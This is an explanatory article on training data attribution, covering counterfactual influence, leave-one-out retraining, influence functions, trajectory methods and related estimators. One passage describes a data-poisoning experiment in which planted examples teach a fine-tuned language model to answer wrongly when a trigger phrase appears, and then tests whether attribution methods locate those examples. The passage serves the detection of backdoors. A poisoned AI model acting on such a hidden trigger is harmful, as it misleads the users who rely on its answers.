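# Can the outputs of generative models be causally attributed to their training data?

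## What does it mean for training data to cause an output?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text, music or other media. Its developers give a learning algorithm a large collection of existing examples, called the training data, and the algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program can produce things of the same general kind. Training data attribution is the attempt to work out which of those examples influenced a particular output. Saying that an example influenced an output is a causal claim, because it implies that the output would have been different without the example. This is a claim about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if something had been different, and it is much stronger than the claim that the output resembles the example.

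People want attribution for different reasons. Artists and writers want credit when a model draws on their work, and many want payment. European author societies have proposed paying authors whose works influenced a generated output, but *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the factors that would establish such influence remain unspecified. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes royalties for AI-generated music based on causal influence, modelled on Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads to rights holders. Engineers want to find the training examples that caused a fault, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, data selection and safety analysis among the uses of attribution. Some researchers want to understand the models themselves. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci,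 Meister and colleagues, 2024), for instance, studies how much of a model's ability to predict a passage comes from having trained on that passage.

### The chain from creator to output

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, set out the sequence of events for image models. Creators make works, the works go into a training set, training turns that set into parameters, and the parameters turn random noise into an image. Most systems that the public uses also take a prompt. Brando (2025), in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, accordingly treats the output as depending on both the prompt and a random variable, which is why one prompt can yield many different pictures of a dog. Chance also enters earlier, because training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in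 random order. As a causal graph, the main line is:

creator → work → training set → parameters → output

Two further arrows run into the parameters, from the starting values and from the order of the examples, and two run into the output, from the prompt and from the noise. An arrow means that a change to the thing at its tail, with everything else held still, can change the thing at its head. (Works also influence other works, which would add arrows between them.)

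In this graph, a work reaches the output only through the parameters, unless a user pastes it into the prompt. Every other work in the training set affects those same parameters. Brando compares the result to a rubber sheet on which each training example exerts a small pull, with each output a point on the finished sheet. The system doesn't record which pulls shaped which part of the sheet, and Brando calls this missing record a "traceability gap". Every work in the training set is therefore a potential cause of every output in a weak sense, because a path of arrows connects them. This sense is nearly useless for attribution, which has to establish how much difference a given work made.

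### Similarity, membership and influence

An output and a work raise three separate questions: whether the output resembles the work, whether the work was in the training set, and whether the output would have differed without it. Each needs different evidence, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others. Judging similarity takes only the output and the work. Membership is a fact about the training set and doesn't depend on what the model later produces. Influence is a comparison between the model and one trained without the work, and that second model usually does not exist.

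Some systems are deliberately limited to measuring similarity. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes retrieving the training examples that a model represents most similarly to its output. It explicitly does not claim that these examples influenced the output, because such a claim would require approximating what retrained models would do.

Membership is nearly straightforward to check when the training set is available, but it still requires a rule for when two texts count as the same. A common rule looks for a shared run of *n* consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), and the answer can change with *n*. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which membership, similarity and influence do not coincide. The researchers trained language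 models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token passages whose second half a model would reproduce exactly when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion parameters yielded 151,598 such passages. When they deleted the exact copies of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, it still completed up to 40% of them word for word.

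Each surviving passage was in the first model's training set and matched that model's output exactly. Yet a model trained without it, or any of the other removed passages, still produced the same completion. Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates elsewhere in the data for every surviving passage they looked up, and some survivors were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share of passages that survived fell to about 1%. The completions therefore depended on training data, but not on the particular copies that an exact match would have identified.

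In image generation too, a training image can closely resemble an output without having a visible effect on it. Dai and Gifford built a generator out of many small networks, arranged so that switching off some of them leaves a model that never saw a chosen image. With 8,192 handwritten digits as training data, they found training images very close to a generated digit, removed the closest one and generated again from the same noise. The digit did not perceptibly change. Training examples can also influence an output without resembling it. Han and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which the most influential examples for a test picture need not show the same kind of object. They also cite work on music in which some pieces similar to an output had negative influence on it.

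Resemblance still has some value as evidence. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) checks several attribution scores against image models retrained without whole clusters of training images, and finds that plain semantic similarity is a strong baseline. In music, according to Han and colleagues, similarity and influence agree poorly on average but do agree on the most influential pieces. However, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) shows a generated car that was still a car after retraining without the images picked out by CLIP, a widely used image-comparison model. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often similarity fails. Similarity looks like a reasonable way to identify possible influences, especially groups of works, but it cannot establish whether any of them affected the output.

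### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians have a standard way to write down what "mattered" means. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the classic account, building on work by Donald Rubin. For any treatment there are two potential outcomes, the result with the treatment and the result without it, and the causal effect is the difference. In attribution the treatment is the inclusion of a unit in the training set. A unit is the piece of training data in question, either a single item or everything by one creator or of one class. If $Y$ is some measurement of the model's behaviour, the effect of the unit is

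$$Y_{\text{with}} - Y_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose a music model assigns a certain chorus a log-probability $Y$ of −40 with a particular song in the training set and −42 without it. The song's effect on $Y$ is 2, so training on it made the chorus about seven times as likely ($e^2 \approx 7.4$).

A given model either trained on the song or did not, so only one of the two numbers is available and the other is counterfactual. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and it applies to medicines and school reforms as much as to songs. Holland also preferred to ask about the effects of causes rather than the causes of effects. Attribution usually starts from the second kind of question, by asking what caused a given output. In the potential-outcomes approach, we instead ask what effect including each unit had.

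Because one outcome is always missing, causal work proceeds in three stages, which Lesci and colleagues describe for language models. The first is to state the estimand, the exact causal quantity that researchers want to measure. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), a sociology methods article, argues that researchers should state it in terms "that exist outside of any statistical model" before choosing any technique. The second is identification, which means showing that, under stated assumptions, observable data suffice to compute the estimand. The third is to choose an estimator, a procedure for approximating the estimand.

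For the song, the estimand might be the average effect on the chorus across all the random ways training could have gone. The identification step is to show that this equals the difference between the average for models trained with the song and the average for models trained without it, provided the developer draws the random starting values and data order in the same way for both groups. Training five models of each kind and subtracting the means is an estimator. Five may be too few, which training more models will fix, but more models won't correct a wrong choice of estimand. Li and colleagues make this point about attribution methods, which may disagree because of approximation error or because they measure different things. Each method has its own behaviour to explain, change to the data and account of how the model would respond.

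The most direct estimand of this kind is the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's behaviour when someone retrains it without one unit. In the form that *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives for diffusion models, a common type of image generator, it is

$$\Delta_i = V(\theta_{D \setminus i}) - V(\theta_D),$$

where $D$ is the full training set, $D \setminus i$ is the same set without unit $i$, $\theta$ stands for the parameters that result from training on each, and $V$ is the behaviour under study, reduced to a single number. This is the earlier difference with its sign reversed, so a negative value means that the unit supported the behaviour. In the example of the chorus it would be −2.

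### Running the experiment

Holland used two examples to show how much the Fundamental Problem depends on circumstances. A child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the old one. A light switch cannot be both on and off at the same moment either, but most people would say that they can see both outcomes by flicking it. They are assuming that the light responds the same way each time and that the first flick does not alter the second.

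Training a model is much more like the light switch than like treating a patient, because it can be repeated from the same starting point. A developer who has kept the data and code, and can pay for the computing, can leave out one song and train again from the beginning. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes how to make the comparison exact by fixing the starting values, the order of the data and every other source of chance, so that the output can vary only with the training data.

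In Holland's example, flicking the switch would prove little if the light had already been flickering for no apparent reason. Training has a similar problem, because the same dataset can yield different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore recasts the problem as predicting how the data changes a distribution of outputs over many training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares the variance between repeated trainings on the same data with the variance from changing which random subset of the data is used. The first was 3.43 times the second for a small image classifier, but only 0.19 and 0.39 times the second for two language models. Averaging over several runs divides the ratio by the number of runs, so the image classifier needs about twenty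 runs per subset to get down to 0.17. These figures are for swapping large subsets. Leaving out a single picture presumably changes far less, so the noise would obscure its effect even more.

Fixing the chance elements, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, avoids this problem but narrows the answer to one specific model. The song may have made the chorus more likely in this model but not in another that differs only in its starting values. A narrow answer may be what someone with a complaint about a particular product wants, but finding out what the song contributes in general requires averaging over many models, which multiplies the computation needed.

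The experiment isn't routine because it takes so much computing. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents an attribution method for large models, includes a true leave-one-out test of 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a language model that is very small by present standards. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs, or 51 per example. Without averaging over seeds, the experiment still takes one run per unit plus one for the full set. Dai and Gifford estimate that training an image model takes days to weeks, and that the number of creators or other sources ranges from a thousand to a million or more. At one day per model, testing a thousand sources would take almost three years on a single machine, and testing a million would take about 2,700 years.

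Several experiments can share one training run, which reduces the compute each one needs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training a single language model with 1.5 billion parameters, altering 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. The experiments barely interfered with one another, and they reproduced the results of five earlier studies. But the ten interventions had to be chosen before training began, so the method offers little help to someone trying to trace an output of a model that has already been trained.

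## Which "what if" question does an attribution method answer?

If computing cost nothing and developers could retrain a model as often as they liked, they would still have to decide what to change in the data, how the model should respond to the change and what to measure afterwards. Li and colleagues argue that a training example has influence only relative to these decisions. They collect them into a specification with three parts: the behaviour $B$ that needs explaining, the intervention $P$ on the training data, and the counterfactual training process $T$, which turns the changed data into a changed model. The influence of unit $k$ on the model's behaviour for a query $q$ is then

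$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}})-B(q;\theta_D)\big].$$

As before, $\theta_D$ is the parameters after training on the full dataset, and $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the parameters after the intervention and counterfactual training. The query is the prompt, passage or picture being investigated, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over any remaining randomness in training or evaluation.

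In the earlier chorus example, the behaviour was the chorus's log-probability, the intervention was deleting one song, and the training process was retraining from scratch. That gave an influence of −2, the leave-one-out effect. Someone could instead give the song a little extra weight, take one further training step and check whether the first word of the chorus became more likely. That is also a reasonable question, and its exact answer might rank a different song first.

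### Behaviour, intervention and training process

People usually want to know why the model wrote this chorus or painted this horse. But text changes in jumps, from one word to another, while most fast methods need a quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, so researchers pick a substitute for the output. For text it may be the loss (the average negative log-probability of the passage's tokens), the logit (the raw score that the model gives one option before turning scores into probabilities) or the margin (that option's lead over its closest rival). The choice matters because training data can have a sizeable effect on the log-probability and practically none on what the model writes. The song made the chorus seven times as likely, but even then its probability was only about 4 in a billion billion, so nobody sampling from either model would ever see it.

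The exact log-probability of an image takes a lot of computation, so Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, use a lower bound that is easier to compute when they attribute images to whole groups of training data, such as an artistic style. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, attribute each of these steps separately, counting down from 1,000 to 0. From any step, they can finish the picture many times with fresh noise and see what the results have in common. For one generated horse, the share of finished pictures that a classifier recognised as a horse rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500. In some cases, the same training image pushed towards the final picture at early steps and away from it at later ones, which a single score for the whole picture would hide.

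Deleting a unit has side effects. If a developer deletes a novelist's books, either training gets shorter or the model sees the remaining books more often, and both could affect the model. Replacing the books with others keeps the amount of data constant, but the answer depends on the replacements. Swapping one blues song for another may change very little, even if blues songs matter a lot. The developer can also reweight the unit, multiplying its share of the loss by some number. Ilyas and Engstrom describe every dataset as a list of such weights, with 0 for an absent example. Methods that avoid retraining usually calculate the effect of a tiny change in weight, and extrapolating from that to complete removal assumes the effect grows in proportion to the change.

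The choice of training process often depends on what the analyst can access. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three situations. An analyst who has the training algorithm can retrain the model, and one who has saved intermediate versions of it (checkpoints) can trace an example's effect through training. But many people have only the final model and cannot redo the original training. For this situation, Wei and colleagues propose training the final model further in two separate runs, one on all the data and one without the example, and comparing the results. The run on all the data is necessary because developers usually stop training before the model has fully settled, so further training changes it even when the example is included. They also average the results over different random orders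 of the examples.

Wei and colleagues call their result sensitivity and reserve contribution for what retraining measures. The two could easily differ. A model that has memorized a song may lose little of it during a few more rounds of training without it, even though the model would not have learned the song without training on it. Murata and colleagues face a related problem with large image models, where even their reference experiment starts from a fixed pretrained model and repeats only the later training, leaving out the group. Anything the pretrained model had already learned about a style stays in both versions, so the score covers only what the later training added.

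### What common methods assume

Many methods don't explicitly specify which "what if" question they answer, and Li and colleagues work out the question each one implies. Several use the gradient of an example's loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient.

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the unit | How the model responds |
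|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Simple readout for the query | Add an artificial loss | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Add weight | One step |
| Trajectory-based methods | Loss on the query | Add weight | Effects added up along the course of training |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Add infinitesimal weight | Re-optimisation close to the existing parameters |
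| Leave-one-out | Any chosen behaviour | Remove it | Retraining |

The similarity row is surprising, because a similarity score doesn't look like an answer to a causal question at all. Li and colleagues construct a question that it answers exactly. Suppose that the model turns each item $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$ and that these features stay frozen. On top sits a simple readout, a weighted sum of the features. Now take one training step with an artificial loss that rewards a higher readout for the training example $x_k$, whatever its label. The weights move by $\eta\,\phi(x_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the readout for the query $q$ changes by

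$$\eta\,\langle \phi(q),\phi(x_k)\rangle,$$

which is the similarity of the two items' features multiplied by a constant. No approximation is involved.

This is correct, but it doesn't make similarity evidence of how a model came to be. Nobody trained the model with that artificial loss, and the calculation works equally well for a picture that was never in the training set, because it concerns a step that someone might take now. Gradient similarity can also be calculated for pictures outside the training set, although its step uses the real training objective.

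### When exact answers disagree

Li and colleagues tested how much the specification matters using logistic regression, a basic classifier whose training has a single best solution, because it is simple enough that they could compute the answers almost exactly. They trained it on 20,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence, then changed one part of the specification and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of items is in the same order in both rankings and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

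| What changed | Comparison | Agreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and slight upweighting | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and heavy upweighting | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 |

The last figure means that the two rankings order a pair of training pictures the same way about 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. Li and colleagues represent re-optimisation with the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A single step follows the example's gradient. Re-optimisation continues until the example's gradient is balanced by that of all the other data, so it moves the parameters furthest in directions where the loss on the other data curves least.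 In this model, slightly upweighting examples and re-optimising ranks them almost exactly as removing them does. One-step scores are therefore presumably almost useless for predicting what removal would do.

Some changes to the specification do not affect the rankings. Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed intervention and training process, two measures of behaviour give identical rankings if one always rises when the other does, so it makes no difference whether one uses the probability of a chorus or its log-probability.

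A method can also estimate its own chosen quantity inaccurately, which is a separate problem called approximation error. Li and colleagues measured this error by keeping the specification fixed and comparing each shortcut with an exact calculation. The shortcut for one-step updates treats the behaviour as linear around the current parameters. As the step grew from 0.01 to 1, its ranking for loss and margin got steadily worse, while its ranking for the logit stayed accurate because the logit is linear in this model. The inverse-Hessian shortcut also got worse as the extra weight grew. When two methods disagree, at least one is inaccurate if they share a specification, but both may be right if their specifications differ. Li and colleagues credit Bae and others with an earlier version of this point, made in 2022 about influence functions and leave-one-out retraining.

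Because logistic regression is very different from an image generator, they repeated the comparisons with a small neural network that classifies photographs. The behaviour and training-process results were similar to those for logistic regression (τ was 0.058 for one step against the inverse Hessian). But agreement between removal and upweighting fell to about zero, and the two effects had matching signs for at most 11% of examples, compared with about half expected by chance. This is probably because the network was still improving when its training ended, so any re-optimisation would shift the behaviour in the same direction, whatever happened to the example. Comparing removal with upweighting requires flipping the sign of one of them, so a shared shift appears as disagreement. Wei and colleagues subtract this shift, and the result suggests that it can outweigh the influence of a single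 example if left in.

### The same choices in a language model

Exact influence rankings are infeasible to compute for large language models, so Li and colleagues planted faults in the training data and tested whether attribution methods could find them. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with explanations and answers. In 500, the final answer was wrong, and in another 500, the explanation belonged to a different question. They tried four attribution methods, each with several measures of the model's behaviour, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.1.

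The best measure of behaviour depended on the fault. Methods that used the logit or margin of the answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers, while those that used the loss on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. Loss over the whole response, a common default, did poorly on wrong answers, probably because the answer is only a small part of the text. Feature similarity alone scored 0.100 on wrong answers, but 0.984 when combined with information about what the model learned from each example and the behaviour being explained.

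In a second test, 500 poisoned examples taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. The trained model did so on 80.9% of such prompts. The best method was TracIn, a trajectory-based method, which scored 0.872 using the answer logit and 0.481 using the response loss. When the query lacked the trigger, the answer logit scored 0.308. Li and colleagues then deleted the 500 examples that TracIn had ranked highest using the answer logit and retrained the model. The attack then worked 5.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% after deleting exactly the poisoned examples. This is the strongest evidence in the study that choosing the right behaviour to attribute helps a method find actual causes, because the examples were actually removed and the model retrained.

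But the right behaviour wasn't enough by itself. Gradient similarity scored only 0.221 with the same answer logit and the same query. In a separate test on mislabelled photographs, switching from loss to logit raised TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered that of LiSSA, an inverse-Hessian method, from 0.535 to 0.421. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the behaviour together with the method and the task. This is sensible, but without exact rankings to compare against, nobody can tell how much of a poor score comes from asking the wrong question and how much from approximating the answer badly.

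### This model or the average model

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ in the definition leaves open the choice between this trained model and an average over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom make the choice precise by splitting the error of a prediction in two. If $f(w)$ is the behaviour after training on dataset $w$, and $\hat f(w)$ is the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

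A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The second term is the variation between training runs on the same data. No method can remove it by looking at the data alone, but fixing the chance elements of training does. Someone who could predict every individual model perfectly could average the predictions to get the effect for the training procedure in general, but that average doesn't determine the individual results. Lesci and colleagues make the same distinction for memorisation and call the averaged version "architectural".

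An average over training runs can also hide an example's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure how an example alters the distribution of results across runs by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the results must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the mean the most. Removing its neighbour changed the mean only modestly but made the models' predictions vary widely, and the neighbour was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. Similarly, a song could make models produce a certain style more consistently across runs without changing how strongly they produce it on average.

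Averaging over training runs can also make probability and log-probability rank songs differently, though they always agree for a single run. Suppose two models trained without song A give a chorus probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and two trained without song B both give it 0.2. B looks more important by mean probability, which is lower without B (0.2 against 0.255), but A looks more important by mean log-probability, which is lower without A (−2.65 against −1.61).

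Several studies have found that influence functions fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy", because the result of a single retraining depends mostly on chance. Their experiments support this, since common methods could approximate the spread of results across runs well.

Results from single runs can be unstable in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts (rollouts). *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes three runs that differed only in random seed. The trained behaviour reached strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on a set of 20 test prompts. After the researchers controlled for fluency, a score based on the direction of each rollout's gradient beat chance in two of the runs. A score based only on the gradient's size also beat chance in two runs, but not the same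 two. Three runs is a very small sample. Each run also generates its own rollouts, so there may be no training example common to all the runs whose influence could be averaged.

### What would this very output have been?

All the questions so far compare how two models behave on the same query. People who ask about attribution often want to know what a particular picture would have looked like if a certain artist's work had not been in the training data. Murata and colleagues explicitly do not claim to answer this. They use "counterfactual" for a comparison, on a given picture, between models trained with and without a group of training examples. Their score measures how much less probable that picture becomes without the group, but not what the other model would have generated instead.

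To find that out, researchers have to run the second model with the same random noise as the first. This is easy for diffusion models because the noise is an explicit input. For each of 60 generated pictures, Georgiev and colleagues removed the most influential training images, retrained, generated again from the same seed and measured how much the pixels had changed. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* and *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) report the same kind of test with 1,000 images removed. The comparison depends on the fact that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same noise, which *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) calls "seed consistency". The pictures are not identical, so some of the change comes from retraining alone. *Diffusion Attribution Score*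 therefore includes a control with 1,000 random images removed.

Text models also use random noise, to choose each next token from a list of probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the existing Gumbel-max trick to separate this noise from the model. The program draws a random number for every possible token from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Reusing the same random numbers with a changed model produces the counterfactual text. If the numbers were not saved, Ravfogel and colleagues can sample numbers consistent with the original text, which yields a range of possible counterfactuals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student essays, by changing the score that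 the prompt asks for and reusing the noise. Neither study removes training data, but the procedure would be the same for a retrained model.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that different ways of drawing the token can give the same probabilities for every model and still imply different counterfactuals. Suppose a model continues a lyric with "river" half the time and with "road" or "sea" a quarter of the time each. Retrained without a certain song, it gives "river" and "road" a quarter of the time each and "sea" half the time. If the original model wrote "road", whether it would have done so without the song depends on how the token is drawn.

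- One program draws a number between 0 and 1 and divides the range in the order river, road, sea. "Road" means that the number lay between 0.5 and 0.75. In the retrained model that stretch belongs to "sea", so the word would certainly have been different.
- Another program uses the order road, river, sea. "Road" occupies the first quarter in both models, so the word would certainly have been the same.
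- With the Gumbel-max trick, the word stays the same in 80% of cases and becomes "sea" in the rest.

The probability of "road" is 25% in both models, so by a comparison of models the song has no influence on it. The way the programmer wrote the sampler determines whether this particular "road" depended on the song. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and by precedent in research on human choice. A company that knows its own sampling code and has saved the noise wouldn't need this justification, because it could run the second model with the same noise and see whether "road" still appears. But reordering the vocabulary could change its answer, even though that order has nothing to do with any songwriter's work.

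## How is influence estimated without retraining the model for every example?

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every training example requires retraining the model once per example. Practical methods replace nearly all of that retraining with calculations that need less compute, and each method relies on an assumption about how training responds to a change in the data. Only retraining can show whether the assumption holds for a given model, so researchers still retrain on samples of the data to check their estimates.

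### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Hampel used them in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation, which Li and colleagues give in a more general form, is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the sum of the losses on all the training examples, and give one example $z_k$ a little extra weight $\alpha$. If training runs to completion, it stops where the total gradient is zero:

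$$\nabla L(\theta_\alpha)+\alpha\,\nabla \ell(z_k;\theta_\alpha)=0.$$

This must stay true as $\alpha$ changes, so the parameters have to move to compensate. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\alpha}+\nabla \ell(z_k)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\alpha}=-H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_k),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$. By the chain rule, the behaviour $B$ then changes at the rate

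$$\frac{dB}{d\alpha}=-\nabla B^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_k).$$

Deleting the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so $\alpha=-1$ and the sign reverses. This extends a formula for infinitesimal changes to a full deletion.

A model with one parameter shows the error in this approximation. The model fits a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2 and 6, with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ for each data point $x$. The best fit is the mean, 3. There, the gradient of the loss on the 6 is $3-6=-3$. Each data point adds 1 to the Hessian, so $H=3$. If the behaviour is the value of $\theta$, extra weight on the 6 raises it at the rate $-\tfrac13\times(-3)=1$. Removing the 6 reduces its weight by 1, so the formula predicts a fit of $3-1=2$. The actual fit without the 6 is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

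The error arises because the formula divides by three, although only two numbers remain after the deletion. With $n$ numbers, the predicted shift is smaller than the true shift by a fraction $1/n$, which is a third here and a millionth for a million numbers. The error is negligible in this model when one number is deleted from a large dataset, but not when a large group is deleted. For example, deleting half the numbers moves the mean twice as far as the formula predicts.

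*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises the more serious problems that arise with neural networks. The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train that long, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, which makes the formula fail. The standard fixes alter the Hessian so that it has a usable inverse, but the paper cites earlier work showing that this moves the result away from the leave-one-out effect.

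The Hessian is also enormous. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about $1.5\times10^{16}$ entries. The least computationally demanding solution is to ignore curvature and replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a comparison of two gradients. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each linear layer by a product of two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass over the training data. TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations among the gradients. Researchers also compress the gradients. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), LoRIF's compact storage extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters.

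Sindlinger and colleagues also scale every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the scores. This may well produce a more useful ranking, but the scaled score no longer estimates how much the behaviour would change, because an example with a large gradient may really have a large effect.

### Following the training run

Trajectory methods don't assume that training reached a minimum. The simplest is TracIn, from 2020, which *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) writes as a sum over saved checkpoints $t$:

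$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(z_k;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(q;\theta_t).$$

A training step on $z_k$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z_k)$, which lowers the loss on the query $q$ by roughly $\eta_t$ times the dot product of the loss gradients for $z_k$ and $q$. Adding up these reductions over training estimates how much $z_k$ lowered the query's loss. The method needs a gradient for every example at every checkpoint, but no Hessian. It assumes that an example's effect on the parameters at any step lasts until the end of training.

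Fitting the mean of 1, 2 and 6 shows why that is often false. Suppose gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 has already reached the mean, 3. At every step, the 6 pulls the fit up by 0.3 and the other two numbers together pull it down by the same amount. Extra weight $\alpha$ on the 6 therefore pushes the fit up by a further $0.3\alpha$ per step. But each step also undoes 30% of any existing displacement, because the three numbers together pull the fit back towards their mean. Each push shrinks to 70% of its original size after one step and about 3% after ten, so the total converges to $0.3\alpha\,(1+0.7+0.49+\dots)=\alpha$, which is the influence-function result. Adding up the pushes without the shrinkage gives $30\alpha$ after 100 steps, which is thirty times too large. In a model with many parameters, the shrinkage differs between directions, so ignoring it can change the ranking of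 examples as well as the size of their scores.

More careful methods include this shrinkage. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from a 2019 formula for the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step $t$:

$$\eta_t\,\nabla \ell(q;\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s H_s)\Big]\nabla \ell(z_k;\theta_t).$$

The product in brackets generalises the factor 0.7, with one term for each later step. It describes plain gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step and scales each parameter's update separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the estimates from both versions with actual retraining, in which they left an example out of one step and repeated the rest of the run. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation,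 which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The AdamW version raised the correlation from 0.480 to 0.842 for GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia text, and from 0.330 to 0.665 for Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on instructions.

Those are the best results for each language model, and both come from the smallest learning rate tested. With a learning rate twelve times as large, the corrected method reached only 0.276 on Llama. A linear approximation of each training step is less accurate when the steps are larger. The errors accumulate over the steps that follow an example, so its score is least reliable if the model used it early in a long run.

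MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative exactly, which gives the effect of an infinitesimal change in any example's weight on a chosen behaviour for one particular training run. The algorithm starts with the gradient of that behaviour at the finished model and works backwards through training one step at a time. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the behaviour, then passes the remaining sensitivity back to the previous step. Saving every intermediate state of the model would take too much memory, so the algorithm recomputes most of them.

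In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which for a small image classifier was 15 minutes on one processor. Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK (described below) and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single query. But MAGIC has to start again for every query, while the other two take roughly the same total computation however many queries there are. Attributing a thousand outputs with MAGIC would therefore take as much computation as several thousand training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses how to handle many queries together. MAGIC also requires the trained model to change smoothly as the data weights change, and with many standard training recipes it does not. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out everything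 the model learned in those steps.

### Learning from random subsets

Ilyas and others took a different approach in 2022 with datamodels, which treat training as a black box. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records the behaviour of each and fits a regression:

$$f(S)\approx \beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i.$$

Here $f(S)$ is the behaviour after training on the subset $S$, and $\beta_i$ is the contribution of example $i$. Once fitted, the regression predicts the behaviour for any other subset without further training. The method needs no gradients and makes no assumptions about the optimiser. But it has to estimate one coefficient for every training example, which requires training a great many models. It also assumes that the contributions are additive.

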